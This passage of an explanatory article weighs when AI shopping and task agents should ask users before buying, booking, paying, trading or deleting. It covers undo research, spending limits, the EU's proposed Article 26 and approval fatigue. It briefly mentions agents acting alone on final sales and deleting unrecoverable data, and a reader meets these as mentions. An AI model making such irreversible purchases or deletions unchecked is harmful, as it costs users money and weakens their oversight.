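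The chance of noticing a mistake depends on the purchase. A user will spot boots in the wrong size within a minute of opening the box, but she may never find out that her hotel was $20 cheaper on another site. If an agent buys a Christmas present in October, the return period may end before anyone unwraps it.

A refund also covers only the price. Suppose an agent books a $420 flight for the wrong day, and the user misses her sister's wedding. If being there was worth $2,000 to her, she has lost $2,420, and a full refund would return only 17% of that. Even at a 2% chance of error, the expected loss that no refund covers is $40, which is enough to justify the agent asking her many questions before it books.

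An agent often can't know about such consequences. It may see a flight to Chicago on a Friday and not know about the wedding on Saturday. It should treat a fixed date or a named event as a reason to ask, however good the refund terms are.

### Research on autonomy and undo

Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from programming. Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software development accounted for about half of the activity, and programmers routinely keep old versions of their work, so the irreversible share could be much higher for shopping agents.

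The study also looked at how people used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is reasonable when a programmer is at the keyboard and can restore yesterday's files, but it works less well when an agent makes a purchase while its user is asleep.

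Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents, a 2025 paper by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, defines five levels by the role the user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can only monitor or stop it. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. Even a very good shopping agent can ask before each purchase, and a poor one can be allowed to buy alone, though it shouldn't be. Under the rule above, the same agent's user could be an observer when it buys printer paper and an approver when it buys plane tickets.

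Other researchers have tried to make more actions reversible. STRATUS, a 2025 system from researchers at IBM and the University of Illinois, uses AI agents to repair faults in cloud computing services. If an attempted repair makes the service worse, the system undoes it and the agents can try something else. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier systems. In this setting, undo makes an agent more useful as well as safer, because a failed attempt does little harm.

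GoEX, a 2024 project from the University of California, Berkeley, lets an agent act first and then has the user decide whether to keep or undo the result. Judging a result is often easier than checking a plan in advance. For actions it can't undo, GoEX tries to limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions.

These methods work best when the user controls whatever the agent changes. A purchase also involves a shop, which may already have packed the parcel. In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed a similar problem by proposing to split long jobs into steps and pair each step with a "compensating transaction", such as cancelling a reservation. They recognized that this wouldn't necessarily restore the earlier state, since other people might have acted on the reservation in the meantime. A refund is also a compensating transaction. It returns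 the price of the headphones but doesn't undo the van's trip to the user's house and back.

### Choices besides asking

Besides asking first, an agent can prevent a costly mistake by keeping to spending limits, choosing something refundable, or waiting before it pays.

Spending limits are the simplest to enforce. A single limit treats a returnable pair of boots and a nonrefundable concert ticket alike, so it would be better to have two, such as $150 for purchases the user can reverse and $25 for the rest. In the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, models encouraged to act alone seldom held back because a sale was final, so software outside the AI model should distinguish the two kinds of purchase and enforce both limits.

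Refundable options are sometimes worth paying extra for. Suppose a hotel room costs $300 without refunds or $304 with free cancellation. If there is a 2% chance of a mistake that wastes the whole $300, the expected loss is $6, so the extra $4 is worth paying. But if the user could spot the mistake right away, asking them before booking is better, because it costs only $0.50. Free cancellation is more useful for problems that nobody can foresee, such as a conference moving to another week.

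A delay lets the agent decide without making the user respond. For example, the agent tells her it will buy the headphones in two hours unless she objects. This is the sixth of the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed in 1978, in which a person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. With a card, the shop can get the $80 approved immediately and wait to ship the headphones and collect the money.

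Whether a delay is better than a question depends on the purchase price. Suppose reading the notice costs the user $0.10, and she sees it in time to stop 70% of mistakes. For an $80 purchase with no refunds, the expected loss from mistakes is $1.60. The delay prevents $1.12 of that, for a net benefit of $1.02. A question prevents all of it but costs $0.50, so its net benefit is slightly higher, at $1.10. For a $40 purchase, the delay is better, with a net benefit of $0.46 compared with $0.30. Delays therefore suit purchases of moderate size, if the user is awake during the wait. They can't help with a flaw that she discovers only when the parcel arrives.

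Banks already delay some payments for similar reasons. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

When the agent asks for approval, it should say what might be wrong. "Approve $140?" gives the user almost nothing to check, so the agent should write something like "These boots are size 10, you asked for 11, and the shop doesn't accept returns." It can ask only about purchases with an unusual feature, such as an unfamiliar seller, a final sale, or a price well above what the user normally pays.

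### Article 26 of the EU's proposal

European lawmakers may soon decide how much of this choice to leave to the user. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital markets. Consumers would get "clear rights" when an AI agent buys for them, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

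Article 26, which covers these agents, would reportedly let users choose whether their agent must always ask for confirmation, may buy alone within limits they set, or never has to ask. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, says the rules should keep consumers in control of automated purchases. In comments in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), he adds that the EU's existing laws on online services and AI don't regulate shopping agents.

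Always asking makes sense for expensive or irreversible purchases, but it would waste a user's time on routine ones like printer paper. Never asking is reasonable only if the agent rarely makes mistakes or can spend very little. Setting limits comes closest to the rule above, especially if users can set a lower limit for things they can't return.

Many people would probably confirm everything an agent does at first. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which consumers seemed comfortable with advice from AI, but most weren't ready to let an agent control their money. They might relax after a few months of good purchases, as Claude Code users did.

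The default setting could matter more than the list of options, because many users never change it. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that the Commission considered requiring companies to switch off addictive features such as autoplay by default, but decided to require an off switch instead. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, fears that people will face one confusing choice after another, as with cookie banners. This criticism is about addictive design, but agent settings could easily have the same problem. Most users shown a screen with 30 permissions would press "accept all", so they would have little control in practice.

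Other parts of the proposal could help. One would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which might stop a provider from asking every week whether a user would like to turn confirmation off. Another would let a free trial become a paid subscription only if the consumer expressly confirmed it when the trial ended. The consumer would then be asked just before being charged, which would be useful if an agent had signed up for the trial. Busch regrets that the rule covers only free trials, so it wouldn't apply to a trial that costs a euro. An agent looking for the lowest price today could easily choose such an offer.

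Under the proposal, breaking any of the new digital fairness duties would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for large cross-border violations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can still change the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The current timetable has them fully binding by 2030 at the latest, and agents may be buying very different things by then.

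### Approvals nobody reads

These calculations assume that a user who is asked for approval catches the mistake, but she may tap "approve" without reading. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its requests for permission. That doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. If an agent makes a mistake in 2% of purchases, a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of them. But someone who has approved 49 good purchases in a row is unlikely to study the 50th closely.

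The rule can account for this. If q is the share of mistakes that the user catches when asked, the agent should ask only if q × p × [L(1 − r) + d] exceeds c. For the $80 headphones with no refund, asking is worthwhile if she catches at least 31% of mistakes. If she catches fewer, the agent should use another safeguard, such as choosing a refundable option or having a second model compare the order with her request. Approving an order without reading it could even hurt her, as with the boots bought through ChatGPT Wallet.

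People do pay attention to some warnings. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about websites' security certificates, which are often false alarms. They clicked through no more than about a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. The two kinds of warning differed in several ways, but the results suggest that agents should ask for approval rarely and only with good reason.

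### Small errors that add up

When an agent makes hundreds of small purchases without asking, a large total loss doesn't by itself show that it should have asked. With a 2% error rate and no refunds, a $20 purchase has an expected loss of $0.40. Answering a question would cost the user $0.50, so the agent should go ahead. After 500 such purchases she can expect to have lost $200, but answering 500 questions would have cost her $250.

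The rule fails when one mistake repeats. If an agent subscribes to the wrong dog food for $20 a month, the loss after a year is $240, so the agent should base its calculation on the price of the whole subscription. Sellers could also split a $400 charge into 20 payments of $20 to stay below the limit. A weekly budget would catch this if it covers every card and wallet the agent uses.

A regular summary of purchases also helps the user catch mistakes. Fifty purchases of $20 contain one mistake on average. Spending two minutes on the list uses $1 worth of her time and gives her a good chance of finding a $20 error. The summary works best if it arrives while the purchases can still be returned.

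### Too many disputes, and too little care

Agents could also flood the dispute system. If a provider's agents make a million purchases a month and 2% are mistakes, disputing all of them would cost shops and banks $400,000 a month at $20 per dispute. The volume could grow if agents file the disputes themselves. If a claim no longer takes a user $10 worth of effort, she can let her agent spend up to $250 by card without asking, instead of $150. Her costs fall, while the shop's and the banks' stay the same or rise.

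An agent should try the shop's return process first and dispute a payment only when it has valid grounds. Limiting how many disputes an agent may file could also block honest claims after a faulty update, so it would be better to charge providers for the cost of handling their agents' mistakes.

Easy refunds might also make providers less careful. For an $80 purchase on a payment rail with no refunds, the agent should ask the user first once its error rate exceeds about 0.6%. For a card purchase, that threshold rises to 2.8% if only the user's own costs count, so a provider could use card refunds to excuse an agent that makes four times as many mistakes. Including everyone's costs lowers the card threshold to about 0.9%, which leaves much less room for this excuse.

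Providers should count how often their agents buy the wrong thing, whether or not the user gets a refund. Otherwise a generous return policy could hide an agent's mistakes. They should also be cautious about using average error rates after an update, because a new fault can affect every user at once. Releasing the update to a small share of users first would limit the damage while the error rate is unknown.

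### Groceries, travel, bills, investments and deleted files

The right amount of autonomy varies widely between everyday tasks. The figures in the table are invented but plausible. They include only the user's losses and put the cost of asking the user at $0.50.

| Action | Chance of error | Loss if it stands | Share recovered | Trouble of recovery | Expected loss | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
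| Buy one grocery item | 3% | $5 | 0% | $0 | $0.15 | No |
| Book a nonrefundable flight | 5% | $420 | 0% | $0 | $21.00 | Yes |
| Pay the usual electricity bill | 0.1% | $140 | 90% | $10 | $0.02 | No |
| Pay a bill with new bank details | 5% | $900 | 0% | $0 | $45.00 | Yes |
| Buy $10,000 of a fund | 1% | $10,000 | 98% | $10 | $2.10 | Yes |
| Move a folder to the trash | 1% | $200 | 99% | $2 | $0.04 | No |
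| Delete the folder permanently | 1% | $200 | 0% | $0 | $2.00 | Yes |

In a grocery order, no single item is worth asking the user about, but a basket of 30 has an expected loss of $4.50, and skimming the list might take $1 worth of time. The agent should fill the basket alone and send the user one list before the shop's deadline for changes. It can skip the list if the basket is nearly identical to last week's. Allergies are an exception because the harm from a wrong ingredient doesn't depend on its price. An agent shopping for someone with a peanut allergy should ask before accepting any substitute whose ingredients it can't confirm.

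**Travel.** Flights are expensive, their terms are strict, and a mistake can have consequences that no refund covers, so the agent should normally ask before booking. In the United States, if a user books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, the airline must either let her cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment. If a low fare is about to disappear and the user can't be reached, the agent could book it and tell her immediately. This would still be risky. If there is a 10% chance that she won't look within a day, the expected loss is $2.10. An agent that books through a travel website may also lose the protection, since the federal rule binds only airlines. Hotels with free cancellation are much safer to leave to the agent, up to the user's spending limit.

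**Bill payment.** An agent can pay a familiar company without asking if the amount is in the usual range. Asking can do more harm than paying. If there is a 20% chance that a user on vacation misses the question and has to pay a $30 late fee, asking costs her an average of $6 in late fees. The agent shouldn't pay alone if the company's bank details are new, because new details are a common sign of invoice fraud and an instant transfer is very hard to get back. The user's approval isn't enough either, since the same fake invoice could fool her. She should check the new details by calling the company on a number she already has.

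**Investments.** A user whose agent buys the wrong fund can sell it the next day, but only at the new price, and exchanges cancel only trades with obvious errors. The table uses an assumed average loss of 2%, which on a $10,000 purchase is enough to justify asking her first. A mistaken sale can be worse, because buying the fund back doesn't necessarily cancel the tax on her gains. Agents could reasonably make small, regular payments into a fund the user has already chosen without asking each time. They should ask before any other trade, and they shouldn't trade with borrowed money at all, because she could lose more than she invested.

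Whether an agent may delete data alone should depend almost entirely on whether a copy survives. An agent can safely move old files to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days, but it should ask before emptying the folder. For a company's database, the recovery share should count as zero until someone has successfully restored a backup, as GitLab's accident showed. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change or delete the backups.
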